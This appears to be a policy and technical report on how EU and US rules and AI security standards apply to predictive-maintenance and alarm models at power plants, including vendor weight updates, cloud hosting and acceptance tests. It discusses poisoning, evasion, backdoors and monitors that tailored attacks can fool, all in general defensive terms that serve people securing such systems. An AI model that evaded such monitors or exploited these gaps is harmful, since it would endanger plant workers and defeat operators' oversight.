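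If a power company builds the model for its own use, the Cyber Resilience Act does not apply because nobody has sold a product. The AI Act can still apply, because it treats a company that develops an AI system for its own use as the system's "provider". The AI Act also covers providers outside the EU that sell into the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

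### When is AI a "safety component"?

AI can become high-risk in two ways, according to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026). It may be a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside assessment (Annex I), or have one of the uses listed in Annex III. A pump maker that builds a model into its pumps would check Annex I, while a power company that adds one to its control room would check Annex III, which lists safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply.

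Recital 55, in the Act's explanatory introduction, describes these components as systems that directly protect infrastructure, people or property but are not needed for the infrastructure to function. A fire alarm in a data centre is the standard example, because the centre can run without it.

The amendments in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July 2026, rewrote the legal definition. A component now qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. The provider decides the intended purpose, so a supplier could market the pump model purely as a way to cut maintenance costs, but it would still have to consider what happens when the model fails. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* points out that this second test can cover systems that seem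 unrelated to safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, read the category more narrowly. The company using the AI must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments give to providers of essential services under another directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same model at a company without that status is not high-risk. A critical entity does not have to tell its supplier about its status, so the supplier may not know it is selling a high-risk system unless the purchase documents call for one.

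The draft lists six safety functions. One is detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise the infrastructure if nobody dealt with them, which sounds very like the pump model. Yet the examples on the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page mostly point the other way:

- **High-risk:** a system that detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on critical functions, such as grid stability or shutdowns.
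- **Not high-risk:** a system that detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check.
- **Not high-risk:** a system that warns the control centre of a coming outage, so that an operator can switch loads.
- **Not high-risk:** a predictive-maintenance tool for gas pipelines, where other safety systems keep working independently.

The line between the two anomaly detectors seems blurry, since supporting a decision and giving an operator something to check are often the same task. The Commission's reasoning is also inconsistent. It excludes predictive maintenance for roads partly because the system "can function without it", but includes a detector of heavy loads on weak bridges, which it compares to an emergency button, even though the bridge can function without that too. Recital 55 supports including the bridge detector, because a safety component is by definition something the infrastructure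 can run without.

### The three versions of the model

The table assumes that the power company is a critical entity. Its results are judgements based on the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), which are not binding. The guidelines acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

| Version | High-risk? | Reason |
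|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Probably not | It resembles the predictive-maintenance tools, provided other safeguards would catch the fault |
| Alarm | Probably not, but arguable | It resembles the outage warning, because an operator decides what to do |
| Control | Probably | It directly protects the pump or transformer, with no person in between |

The argument for excluding the alarm version depends on the alarm being one of several precautions. If the company has stopped inspecting the bearings because it trusts the model, that condition no longer holds, and a fault the model misses could injure someone near the pump. Stopping inspections could also make the model a critical digital asset at an American nuclear plant.

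The draft also excludes a model that forecasts grid imbalances every 15 minutes, although it acknowledges that the model's errors could affect grid stability. Its stated reason is that the model is not directly linked to the harm. American grid rules would probably cover such a model if operators acted on its forecasts immediately.

Under Recital 55, components used solely for cybersecurity are not safety components. A model that watches a grid company's network traffic for intruders is therefore not high-risk, though one that watches its fences can be. The American grid and defence rules do cover security tools, which seems wiser, since other protections depend on them. A detector of false meter readings, like those Chen and colleagues tested, is hard to classify. If it is used only to find attackers, the exclusion probably applies. If it also finds broken meters and operators rely on it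 to keep the grid stable, it looks more like the Commission's high-risk example.

### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires high-risk systems, including the control version of the pump model, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lives.

The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the model is and how that accuracy was measured. A buyer could then compare suppliers' detection rates, which none of the certificates described so far would allow.

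The model must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings. Suggested methods include backup and fail-safe plans, and a conventional temperature alarm would serve as a backup. If a model keeps learning in use, the provider must guard against its outputs distorting its later training data. A model that stops pumps early, for example, will collect very few readings from badly worn bearings.

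The provider must take cybersecurity measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or any pre-trained parts (poisoning), inputs designed to make the model err (evasion), and attacks on confidentiality, including theft. A provider could still argue that a measure is not appropriate, but could hardly claim that the attack was unforeseen.

Article 15 also covers drift better than the security standards do. It requires consistent performance, which a drifting model fails to provide even if no one has attacked it. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after sale, and the Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a voluntary template for this monitoring.

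Article 15 sets no numerical threshold. The fixed grid detectors described earlier caught most ordinary attacks but none of the tailored ones, and the article gives no way to tell whether that is "appropriate". Providers of AI for critical infrastructure also assess their own compliance. Among the uses in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor. Once the model is already running, an authority may disagree with the provider's assessment and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

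### Military use and nuclear plants

The AI Act does not apply to AI supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes. The pump model that the valve company sells to a navy would be exempt, but the same model sold to power stations would have to comply. The Cyber Resilience Act also exempts products made or modified exclusively for defence or national security, and NIS2 lets governments exempt companies' defence work. European law therefore leaves the security of military AI mostly to national governments and their contracts.

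Nuclear plants have no such general exemption. NIS2 covers companies that generate nuclear electricity. However, a government may treat some of their activities as a matter of national security, and the network code contains a similar reservation. The AI Act has no separate rule for nuclear plants, so their position depends partly on the directive that defines critical entities. Under that directive's recitals, electricity generation can include the parts of a nuclear plant that transmit electricity, but not the specifically nuclear parts that other law covers. On the Commission's reading of the Act, an AI model used on the plant's main transformer could be high-risk, while one used on a reactor cooling pump would probably be left to the national nuclear regulator.

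### Later dates and unfinished standards

The July amendments delayed the rules for high-risk AI from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Machinery now falls under its own regulation, to which the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements by August 2028.

Older systems are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A supplier that sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling units of the same type and design afterwards. The amendments do not settle whether retraining counts as a significant design change. If it does not, a supplier could install new weights every month for years without having to meet Article 15. Counting it would give companies a reason not to retrain exempt models, even ones that have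 drifted.

The European Union gave the lack of standards as one reason for the delay. A provider that follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one that the EU has requested and listed in its Official Journal, is legally presumed to comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The only harmonised standard for the Act so far is EN 18286 on quality management, whose listing the Commission announced on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). It covers how a provider organises its work. The standards meant to supply the technical detail for Article 15, on cybersecurity, accuracy and robustness, are unfinished. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, has its own AI security standard,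 but following it brings no presumption of compliance.

How these standards are developed is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness in November 2026. Her request matters because a committee that defines an adequate evasion test will in practice decide how much protection Article 15 gives.

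Standards work for the Cyber Resilience Act is further along. ETSI put 17 standards forward for approval in August (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*), and the first European standard supporting the law was published on 18 November (European Commission, *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*). This work could also affect AI, because a high-risk system that meets the Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15, provided the supplier's declaration of conformity covers the protection Article 15 requires. The same does not apply to accuracy or robustness. Suppliers will be tempted to rely on standards for ordinary software and add a few lines about poisoning.

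### Is a duty without a standard better than the American approach?

Article 15 does not apply until December 2027. An American nuclear plant already has to defend the control version of the pump model against attack, and inspectors can check whether it does. In Europe, comparable protection currently comes from NIS2 and the network code. Like the American rules, these do more to keep intruders away from a model than to make the model hard to fool.

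Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the July amendments were mostly cosmetic and only gave the EU more time. That is a little harsh, because the new definition of a safety component changes which systems count as one, but the delay does not supply the missing tests. The duties are also vague, so a careful supplier may pay for tests that an authority later considers inadequate, while a careless one can assert compliance without testing and wait to see whether anyone objects.

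Even so, the explicit duty is probably worth having for the control version. American regulators have broad rules that can cover poisoning and evasion, but an inspector has to derive the AI-specific questions from them. Article 15 puts those questions in the law, requires the provider to publish an accuracy figure, and covers failures that no attacker caused. For the alarm version, which more plants are likely to install, European law may add little beyond NIS2.

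A power company can copy Article 15's list of attacks into a purchase contract without waiting for the standards bodies. It can also add the numbers the law leaves out, such as the share of simulated bearing faults the model must still flag when someone has falsified the vibration readings.

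## What happens when a vendor hosts or updates the model?

A vendor can change how a monitoring model behaves by replacing its weights, without changing the program's version number, open ports or interface. The grid rules may not require a utility to do anything about such an update. The nuclear and defence-contractor rules probably do, but they focus on whether the system is still secure, and an update can make a model miss more faults without making the system less secure. If the vendor also hosts the model in the cloud, a utility with a medium- or high-impact system will struggle to comply with the grid rules.

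### An overnight update under CIP-010

Suppose the gas-fired station with three 600 MW generators bought its three pump-alarm models from a vendor and runs them on one server. The server has a medium impact rating, so the utility has to follow CIP-010, NERC's standard on configuration changes. (If each model had its own low-impact server, CIP-010 would not apply.) The vendor uses its approved remote connection to install new weights trained on readings from many customers' pumps. The new weights are better on average but worse at this station, where they flag 90% of bearing faults instead of 95%.

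Under CIP-010-4, the version now in force, the utility keeps a written record, or baseline, of how each system is set up. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *A Tale of Two Baselines* lists what the baseline includes, and the table applies that list to the pump server.

| Item | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system or firmware | Release 9.4 | Release 9.4 |
| Commercial and open-source software | Monitoring program 4.2 | Monitoring program 4.2 |
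| Custom software | None | None |
| Open network ports | 443 | 443 |
| Security patches | All up to March | All up to March |
| Weights file (not a required item) | January weights | April weights |

A vendor can update a model without changing any of the five entries required in the utility's baseline. The utility must verify who supplied new software and that nobody has tampered with it, but only before a change that departs from the baseline, as FERC's *Lessons Learned from Commission-Led CIP Reliability Audits* (2025) explains. Ampyx Cyber's *AI Change Management for Utilities* warns that a vendor's update can bypass the baseline in this way. The utility could sensibly treat a weights file as software and record it, but an auditor would find it hard to fault a utility that didn't.

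CIP-015, the network-monitoring standard, relies on another kind of baseline, a record of normal traffic. A monitoring tool might detect a large file arriving from the vendor, but it would not detect if the model later failed to send an alarm.

### The next version of CIP-010

NERC's *CIP-010-5* drops the baseline list. The utility must instead authorise changes to how its security controls behave, such as network access rules, malware protection and logging. FERC approved the standard in *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026), partly because a fixed list is a poor fit for virtual machines that are no longer tied to a particular server.

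The word "behaviour" refers to the security controls, not to the system's main job. New weights that make a model miss more bearing faults do not weaken a firewall, so the utility would not have to authorise them on that ground. If the model searched login records for intruders, new weights could change how well the utility detects an attack. The utility would then probably have to authorise the update and verify that detection had not suffered. However, the utility decides for itself which changes fall under the rule.

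Under a stricter rule in the new version, utilities must check the source and integrity of software before installing it, even if no baseline changes, as long as the vendor provides a way to do so. If a utility treats weights as software, this check would stop an intruder from substituting a file, but a vendor update that makes the model perform worse would still pass because it is authentic and intact. High-impact systems also need a test before each authorised change, but only to show that the security controls still work.

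CIP-010-5 becomes mandatory on the first day of the first calendar quarter starting at least 24 months after FERC's order took effect. *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (Troutman Energy Report, 2026) gives the order's effective date as 26 May 2026, which puts the deadline at 1 July 2028, although the article states 1 April. Utilities can adopt the new rules early on one of three dates, the first of which was in late November 2026. NERC was already drafting a further version, CIP-010-6, in May 2026 (Johnson, *2025-06 Project Update*, 2026).

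Utilities may get exceptions for sealed products, because several of the new requirements apply only "per system capability". If a device cannot meet one of these requirements, the utility can use another safeguard. NERC's example is a "black box" device with few settings, which could include a vendor's sensor with a built-in model. FERC worried that utilities would grant themselves exceptions without telling anyone, so it ordered NERC to write criteria for exceptions and make utilities report each one they use.

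### The same update at a nuclear plant and a defence contractor

The overnight update could hardly happen at a nuclear plant where the pump model is a critical digital asset, because someone has to carry the new weights past the one-way network and the plant must evaluate them first. 10 CFR 73.54 has no list of baseline items, so the plant can't skip the evaluation on the grounds that weights aren't listed. But the evaluation covers protection against cyberattack, and a plant could complete it without measuring how many faults the new model detects.

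A defence contractor has to follow NIST SP 800-171 if the model's server is in scope. Truyo's *CM.L2-3.4.1* quotes guidance that a baseline includes version numbers, patches and "configuration settings and parameters". The guidance almost certainly means things like password settings, although machine-learning engineers also call a model's weights parameters. A contractor can still add the weights file to its baseline with little effort. It must then analyse how a change to the weights would affect security before making it. According to CSF Tools' *PR.IP-1*, Revision 3 of SP 800-171 adds a check after the change that the system still meets its security requirements, but CMMC uses Revision 2.

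The nuclear and contractor rules are therefore more likely than CIP-010-4 to make someone notice the new weights. But under all of them, an organisation has to add its own test to check whether the model still finds failing bearings.

### Which changes need a new approval or test?

New weights mainly require a test to show whether the component still does its job. Approval covers what the component may do and have access to, so a new permission needs approval even if the weights are identical. Ampyx Cyber proposes a list of changes to AI tools that should reopen a decision, including new permissions, data connections, model versions and features that a vendor switches on by itself. The table adapts that idea to the pump model and to a language-model assistant that reads its alarms, and the answers in it are judgements.

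| Change | New test? | New approval? | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes | Not if the job stays the same | Any fault may now go unflagged |
| Training data | Once someone retrains the model | For a new data source | Bad data has no effect until retraining |
| Alarm threshold | Yes | No | It changes both missed faults and false alarms |
| Assistant's prompt (its standing instructions) | Yes | If the prompt gives it new tasks | One sentence can change its behaviour as much as new weights |
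| Connected tools or data | Yes | Yes | The assistant can see or do more, and outsiders have more places to plant instructions |
| Permissions | Yes | Yes | An assistant that could only read may now be able to act |
| Removal of a human decision | Yes | Yes, with a new look at scope | An alarm version becomes a control version |

Prompts are easy to overlook because they often have no version number, and the vendor of a hosted assistant may edit a prompt the utility has never seen. Ampyx Cyber suggests keeping the model's exact identifier, the version date, the release notes, the test results and the decision whether to roll back. With these records, engineers investigating a missed fault could tell which model was running at the time.

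### CIP-013 and a bill of materials for AI

CIP-013 covers cybersecurity risks from suppliers. NERC wrote the first version in response to FERC's Order No. 829. For high- and medium-impact systems, a utility must have a plan for assessing these risks when it buys equipment, software or services. Its purchasing process must address six matters: notice of security incidents at the vendor, a coordinated response to them, notice when a vendor's employee should lose access, disclosure of known vulnerabilities, checks on software integrity, and control of the vendor's remote access.

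None of the six items covers notice of retraining. The pump vendor has suffered no incident and knows of no vulnerability, so it could satisfy all six and still change the weights without telling the utility. The standard also doesn't require the utility to show the actual contract terms or the vendor's performance under them, so a utility can ask for a notice clause, fail to get it and still comply.

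FERC has ordered NERC to extend its supply-chain standards to certain other network-connected equipment within 18 months of the order's effective date. The extension should help with tools such as the forecast server that comes under the CIP rules only because it sits inside a protected network.

A software bill of materials lists the parts of a program, including code that the vendor took from elsewhere. If someone finds a flaw in one of those parts, the utility can look up whether it is affected. Two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for AI. A bill of materials for the pump model could list:

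- the weights file, with its version, date and hash (a short code that changes if the file does)
- any existing model that the vendor started from, and who made it
- the training and test data, with sources and dates
- the program and code libraries that run the model
- the alarm threshold and the latest test results

For an assistant, the list should also include the prompt and the connected tools. CIP-013 does not require such a list, and vendors may resist describing training data that came from other customers. The model's hash is probably the most useful entry. A server that compares it with the approved hash every morning would detect an overnight update within hours, but could not tell whether the new weights work well.

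### Why cloud hosting is difficult

If the vendor runs the model on its own cloud service, the utility has no weights file to check. A larger problem, described in FERC's 2025 audit report, is that the CIP standards in force do not mention cloud services. The standards date from a time when utilities kept their computers on their own premises. Utilities can still use the cloud for low-impact systems, but FERC staff think it unlikely that a utility can prove compliance for medium- and high-impact ones.

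The utility must have background checks on people with access, for example, but the cloud provider's staff are not its employees. It must record a baseline for the system, but the provider keeps the system's details secret. It must also assess the system for vulnerabilities, and FERC staff doubt that a provider would let a customer probe its servers. But the requirement they cite accepts a paper assessment, so this obstacle is more serious for high-impact systems, which need a hands-on assessment every three years.

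The auditors describe two failures, both involving security services rather than grid controls. One utility used a cloud service to control physical access to its sites, and another used one to verify logins. Neither had a written agreement with its provider on who was responsible for what. Staff also found vendors advertising cloud services as CIP compliant when the services met only some of the standards.

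A utility can also fall out of compliance even if its model and provider stay the same. Suppose a control centre with a low rating operates 1,450 MW of generation and uses a dispatch model in the cloud. If the company takes on 60 MW of small solar plants, the total reaches 1,510 MW, the rating rises to medium, and the cloud service becomes a compliance problem. FERC staff count small generators on local networks towards the total, and found companies operating more than 500 of them, with a combined capacity of over 1,700 MVA.

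The advisory version of the pump model is easier to host because it will often fail the 15-minute test and so fall outside these rules. Since January 2024, utilities have also had a way to store protected information about their systems in the cloud, but most have been reluctant to try it, according to Energy Central's *The power industry needs a new path to the cloud*.

### What the newer cloud rules and guidance change

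FERC's 2026 order makes it easier for a utility to run virtual machines on its own hardware, but it doesn't settle how the standards apply to cloud services. Morgan Lewis' *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026) warns that cloud services may add to a utility's supply-chain duties.

NERC plans to address this with a parallel "100 series" of standards. For each asset, a utility could choose the existing rules or the new series, but not both, according to Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026). HSI's *NERC's Proposed CIP-100 Series* (2026) says the main document in the new series would be a security plan dividing duties between the utility and the provider. Such a plan would suit a hosted model much better than a baseline would, because it could state who tests new weights. As of August 2026 the series was still in development, and utilities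 could not yet use it to comply.

The US energy department published its *Energy Sector Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* on 1 December 2026. Ampyx Cyber's *DOE Cloud Cybersecurity Profile* describes it as 244 pages of risks and safeguards for operational technology that depends on cloud services, including 56 lists of controls for the provider. A buyer could use those lists directly in contract negotiations. But the profile is voluntary and, by its own terms, not for regulatory use. Its main text mentions the CIP standards only once, on incident reporting, and it does not resolve the compliance problems.

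### An acceptance test for new weights

The station can protect itself by running every new weights file on a fixed set of labelled events, some of them bearing faults, before installing it. The number of faults in the set matters a great deal. If a model misses each fault with probability m, the chance that it misses exactly k out of n is

P(k) = C(n, k) × mᵏ × (1 − m)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k faults from n. The station wants to notice when detection has fallen from 95% to 90%, so m has risen from 0.05 to 0.10. It also wants to reject a model that is still at 95% no more than one time in 20.

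| Faults in the test | Reject if it misses more than | Chance of rejecting a 95% model | Chance of rejecting a 90% model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 1.6% | 13% |
| 50 | 5 | 3.8% | 38% |
| 100 | 9 | 2.8% | 55% |
| 200 | 15 | 4.4% | 86% |

A test with 20 faults is almost useless here, because the good model misses one on average and the worse model misses two. With 200 faults, the averages are 10 and 20, and a limit of 15 misses separates the models fairly well. The station would still accept about one in seven bad updates. If the vendor sends good updates every month, the station will also reject about one every two years, causing some delay and an argument with the vendor.

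Running the old and new weights on the same 200 faults is a more sensitive test. If the new weights miss at least five faults that the old ones caught, and catch none that the old ones missed, chance alone would produce a result this one-sided at most one time in 32. If the new weights make all the old mistakes plus some extra ones, this comparison detects the fall to 90% about 97% of the time.

The station should still keep the fixed limit. A model that starts at 95% and loses half a percentage point with each monthly update will be at 89% after a year, even though each version differs little from the one before.

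Finding 200 faults would be expensive. No single station has that many on record, so the utility would need simulated faults or examples pooled from other plants. It would learn far less from 200 variations on one simulated fault than from 200 separate breakdowns, and the percentages in the table would be too optimistic if it relied on such variations. The vendor must not see the test events, or it could train the model to pass.

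Healthy readings are plentiful, so false alarms are easier to test. If the old model wrongly flags one healthy reading in 1,000, it should flag about 20 out of 20,000 stored readings, and 40 flags from the updated model would be a clear warning. The readings should come from different pumps and seasons, because consecutive minutes on one pump are nearly identical. Neither test is likely to reveal a backdoor.

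### Pinned versions, contracts and models on site

An acceptance test helps only if the vendor waits for the result before updating the model. **Pinning** means the system runs one exact version of the model until the customer approves another. It costs little and prevents unexpected overnight updates. However, the station also misses improvements, and the pinned model still becomes less accurate as the pumps change. The vendor may eventually stop supporting the old version and force a change at an inconvenient time.

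A contract can require the vendor to give notice before changing the weights, prompt or features, allow time for testing, and provide a way to restore the previous version. For the pump model, 30 days' notice and a rollback within an hour would be reasonable terms. The vendor will charge for keeping old versions ready to run, and a small utility may lack the bargaining power to get these terms. Even with such a contract, the utility remains solely responsible for compliance, so it needs staff to check that the vendor does what it promised. FERC's auditors found that one vendor had failed to carry out a test, required every two years, of a cloud-based access system, and the utility had no controls to catch the failure.

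Running the model on site avoids the cloud problem and gives the utility the weights file, which it can hash, test and pin without the vendor's cooperation. But the utility has to pay for the server and the people who maintain it, and the vendor can no longer monitor every customer's pumps from one place. A model as small as the pump alarm can run on an ordinary server, so a medium-impact station should probably accept these drawbacks. A large language model needs far more expensive hardware, and many utilities will find it cheaper to use a hosted assistant and keep it away from medium- and high-impact systems.

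## What do the newer AI security standards add?

Since late 2023, standards bodies and government agencies have published several documents on AI security. They explicitly address poisoning, evasion and drift, which the older standards mostly leave engineers to work out. All of them are voluntary unless a law, regulator or contract adopts them, and none specifies how many faults a model may miss. The joint guidance on AI in operational technology (OT) from CISA and its partners is probably the most useful for a plant because it also covers what should happen when a model is wrong.

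| Document | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Requirements for how an organisation manages AI | Published December 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Advice on attacks against AI | Published October 2026 |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Published winter 2025–26 |
| Joint OT guidance | Advice on using AI in industrial plants | Published December 2025 |
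| NIST Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | AI priorities within a general cybersecurity framework | Preliminary draft, December 2025 |
| NIST control overlays (IR 8605 series) | Existing security controls adapted to AI | Outline, January 2026 |
| NIST critical-infrastructure profile | Advice on trustworthy AI for infrastructure operators | Concept note, April 2026 |
| NIST SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | General framework for AI risks | Draft, December 2026 |

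### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 27090

ISO/IEC 42001 applies roughly the same process to AI that ISO/IEC 27001 applies to information security, from defining the scope to producing a Statement of Applicability and an optional audit, but its annex lists 38 controls for AI. The main addition is an impact assessment, in which the organisation considers how an AI system could affect people and society. This assessment covers a missed bearing fault that injures a mechanic whatever the cause, including model drift, so 42001 deals with drift more naturally than 27001 does.

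It shares 27001's main weakness, because the power company could choose a scope that covers its customer-service chatbot and leaves out the pump model.

ISO/IEC 27090 (2026), published on 14 October, is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to ISO27001security, it covers at least a dozen kinds of attack, with about a page on what each one is, what it could do to the organisation, and how to detect and mitigate it. An annex maps the attacks to the stages of a model's life and to the assets they threaten. A company's security team can work through the annex attack by attack when doing a risk assessment under ISO/IEC 27001, and an auditor can compare the result with the published list.

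However, a page per attack leaves little room for a test procedure. Because 27090 contains only advice, no company can be certified against it. ISO27001security also criticises it for largely leaving out insiders. That matters at a power station, where the engineers who can already edit the historian are the people best placed to poison the pump model.

### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI's EN 304 223 contains requirements as well as advice. It is based on a British government code of practice, and its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. It also divides duties between the developer and the organisation that runs the system.

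For the pump model, the vendor would have to test the model's security before release and supply a hash so that the station could check the weights file. The station would have to keep logs and should watch for slow changes in the model's behaviour caused by drift or poisoning. The standard also calls for developers to treat a major update as a new version and retest it. That would help with the overnight update described earlier if new weights count as "major", but a vendor that retrains every month has a reason to argue that they don't.

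CISA and its partners list the technical specification that preceded EN 304 223 among the leading AI standards, but warn that current international AI standards mostly suit IT. For example, installing security updates promptly is good practice for a chatbot but awkward for a control-room server that the plant can restart only during a planned shutdown.

### The four principles of the joint OT guidance

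The agencies group their advice under four principles: understand AI, consider its use in OT, establish governance and assurance, and embed oversight and fail-safe practices.

"Understand AI" starts with a table of ten risks that includes drift, false alarms and the loss of manual skills as well as cyberattacks, whereas the nuclear, grid and contractor rules deal mainly with attackers. The agencies want the plant, the vendor and any integrator to agree who is responsible for what at each stage of the system's life. They also want operators to learn how to check a model's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor or their own senses. For example, an operator who doubts the pump alarm could have someone check the bearing with a hand-held thermometer.

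Under the principle on considering AI's use, the company should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. A fixed temperature alarm is cheap and easy to test, so the pump model is worth using only if it finds faults earlier. The company should also ask whether it has the staff to maintain a model for years.

If the company buys the model, the agencies suggest several demands to make of the vendor:

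- details of every AI feature in the product, and of where the models run
- a bill of materials
- the power to switch AI features off
- a version that works without a constant connection to the vendor
- a warning if the vendor finds that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action

The warning goes further than CIP-013, the grid's supply-chain standard, which does not cover poor performance. But the warning would cover the overnight update only if the vendor noticed that the new weights were worse at this station. The list does not include notice of retraining.

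For governance and assurance, the agencies recommend audits, a named role for everyone involved, and the use of MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI. The agencies describe testing in stages. Engineers start on a test system with a rough simulation, which lets them try many versions quickly, then move to realistic equipment that is not in service, and only then to the live plant. The control version of the pump model might be tested first on stored readings, then on a spare controller on a bench, and finally on one pump with a standby beside it.

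### Safety decisions, oversight and fail-safes

The agencies warn against letting language models make safety decisions because AI may be too unreliable to make critical decisions alone and because a language model can invent plausible facts. The pump model only predicts a temperature, so it cannot invent facts, but it may well be unreliable. It is unclear how far the warning reaches, since it refers to "AI such as LLMs", but it can hardly cover everything that fits the agencies' very broad definition of AI. For a predictive model, the practical advice is the agencies' limit on AI control without a human in the loop.

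How a human should be involved depends on what the model does. The advisory version's recommendations can go through the plant's normal process for approving changes. For a model that changes control logic, the agencies suggest points where a person has to step in, triggered by a safety threshold, a disagreement with another sensor or a change in the equipment's state. The control version might adjust the pump's speed by itself within a narrow band but need an operator's approval to go outside it.

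Operators also need to know how often the model is wrong and how its false alarms compare with the number of real faults. Suppose the plant with 200 pumps has 12 real bearing faults a year. At the earlier rate of 288 false alarms a day, it would get about 105,000 false alarms a year, so even if the model caught every fault, only about one alarm in 8,800 would be real. For one alarm in ten to be real, the model could flag only about one healthy reading in a million. The agencies tell operators to make this comparison but do not suggest an acceptable ratio.

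Their advice on records suits a model better than the logging guidance in ISO/IEC 27002. The plant should list its AI components and everything that relies on them, log the models' inputs and outputs, and give each AI system an identity in the logs that is clearly distinct from those of people and ordinary machines. FERC's audits would be easier if utilities did this with their AI assistants.

Fail-safe operation means that a model can fail without causing the process to fail. Plant operators should be able to return to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance what level of performance triggers the switch. Their safety and incident procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the model. For the alarm version, the company might decide that a fixed temperature alarm takes over if the model's average error stays above 3 °C for a week.

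Such a trigger works for drift and crashes, which show up in the figures. It is much less effective against a poisoned model that reports "normal" while one bearing fails, because the model's average error hardly changes. The agencies' example of monitoring, which uses statistics to pick out unusual maintenance predictions, has a similar limit because the prediction looks normal when the model misses a fault. Regular red-teaming, which the agencies also recommend, is more likely to expose the weakness beforehand.

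Going back to manual control also requires people who can still do the work. In their Carnegie Endowment paper *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities for people to step in. If a plant dismisses its mechanics because the model works well, it will be less able to return to manual control when the model fails.

The guidance is less convincing on retraining. The agencies encourage operators to keep refining models with new plant data, even though this risks data poisoning and each refinement makes earlier test results obsolete. They do recommend validating models in a simulated environment before deployment. But if a vendor can show that a pump model still works, not retraining it may be safer. The agencies are suitably cautious about tools that explain a model's reasoning, and leave open whether these are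 adequate for OT.

### How NIST would rewrite a control

An overlay adapts SP 800-53, NIST's main catalogue of security controls, to a particular use. For a workshop in January 2026, NIST (2026) circulated an outline of an overlay for predictive AI, and one of its two use cases is close to the pump model. A company uses AI to analyse sensor data, predict failures and issue work orders, then updates the model according to the maintenance that turned out to be necessary. (That last step needs care. If mechanics open only the bearings that the model flags, worn bearings that it missed will go into the next training set as healthy.)

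The table shows what changes, using CM-4, the control on impact analyses, as an example. It applies the control to the overnight update, in which new weights lowered the share of faults the model flagged from 95% to 90%.

| Part of CM-4 | Existing catalogue | Overlay outline | Effect on the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it | The same | Someone has to look at the new weights first |
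| Explanation | Written for systems in general | Minor changes can greatly alter a model's behaviour, so the analysis also covers the data pipeline, machine-learning software and model behaviour | The analysis should reveal the fall to 90% |

A conscientious engineer who read the new explanation would test whether the model still found failing bearings, a test that the grid, nuclear and contractor rules do not clearly require. But the outline changes only the explanation, which is non-binding guidance on applying the requirement. An organisation could still argue that it had met CM-4 by showing that the new weights introduced no security vulnerability.

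The outline does the same for baseline configurations (CM-2), adding model files, data pipelines and machine-learning software to what an organisation should consider recording. The weights file, which CIP-010-4 does not require in a utility's baseline, would then very probably be listed separately. Under least privilege (AC-6), organisations would consider giving each training pipeline and each running model a separate account with access only to the data it needs.

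A control on quality metrics, SA-15(1), comes closest to setting a pass mark. Under it, organisations are not expected to deploy a model that fails the metrics they set themselves, which can include resilience to known attacks. One station could require its model to flag 95% of faults and another only 80%, and both would follow the overlay.

Parts of the outline are optimistic about what security tools can do. For example, it calls for automated monitoring that identifies attempts to poison or evade a model. A plant could buy such a tool, follow the overlay and still miss attacks tailored to that tool, as the fixed grid detectors did.

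The outline works through 11 controls and proposes 48 more. It is meant for organisations that already apply NIST's set of controls for moderate-impact systems, which many small utilities probably do not. NIST planned to publish the first two of five volumes as drafts by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027, if it had the resources. When NIST renamed the project in October, the project page still had only the January outline, so the 2027 date now looks hard to meet.

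### NIST's profiles and risk framework

The Cyber AI Profile is broader and less detailed than the overlays. NIST (2025) divides it into securing AI systems, using AI for cyber defence and thwarting attacks that use AI, and took comments on the preliminary draft until 30 January 2026. Inside Privacy's *NIST Publishes Preliminary Draft of Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* explains that the profile places these areas on top of the outcomes in NIST's voluntary Cybersecurity Framework. A utility that already organises its security programme around that framework could use the profile to see where its AI models need attention.

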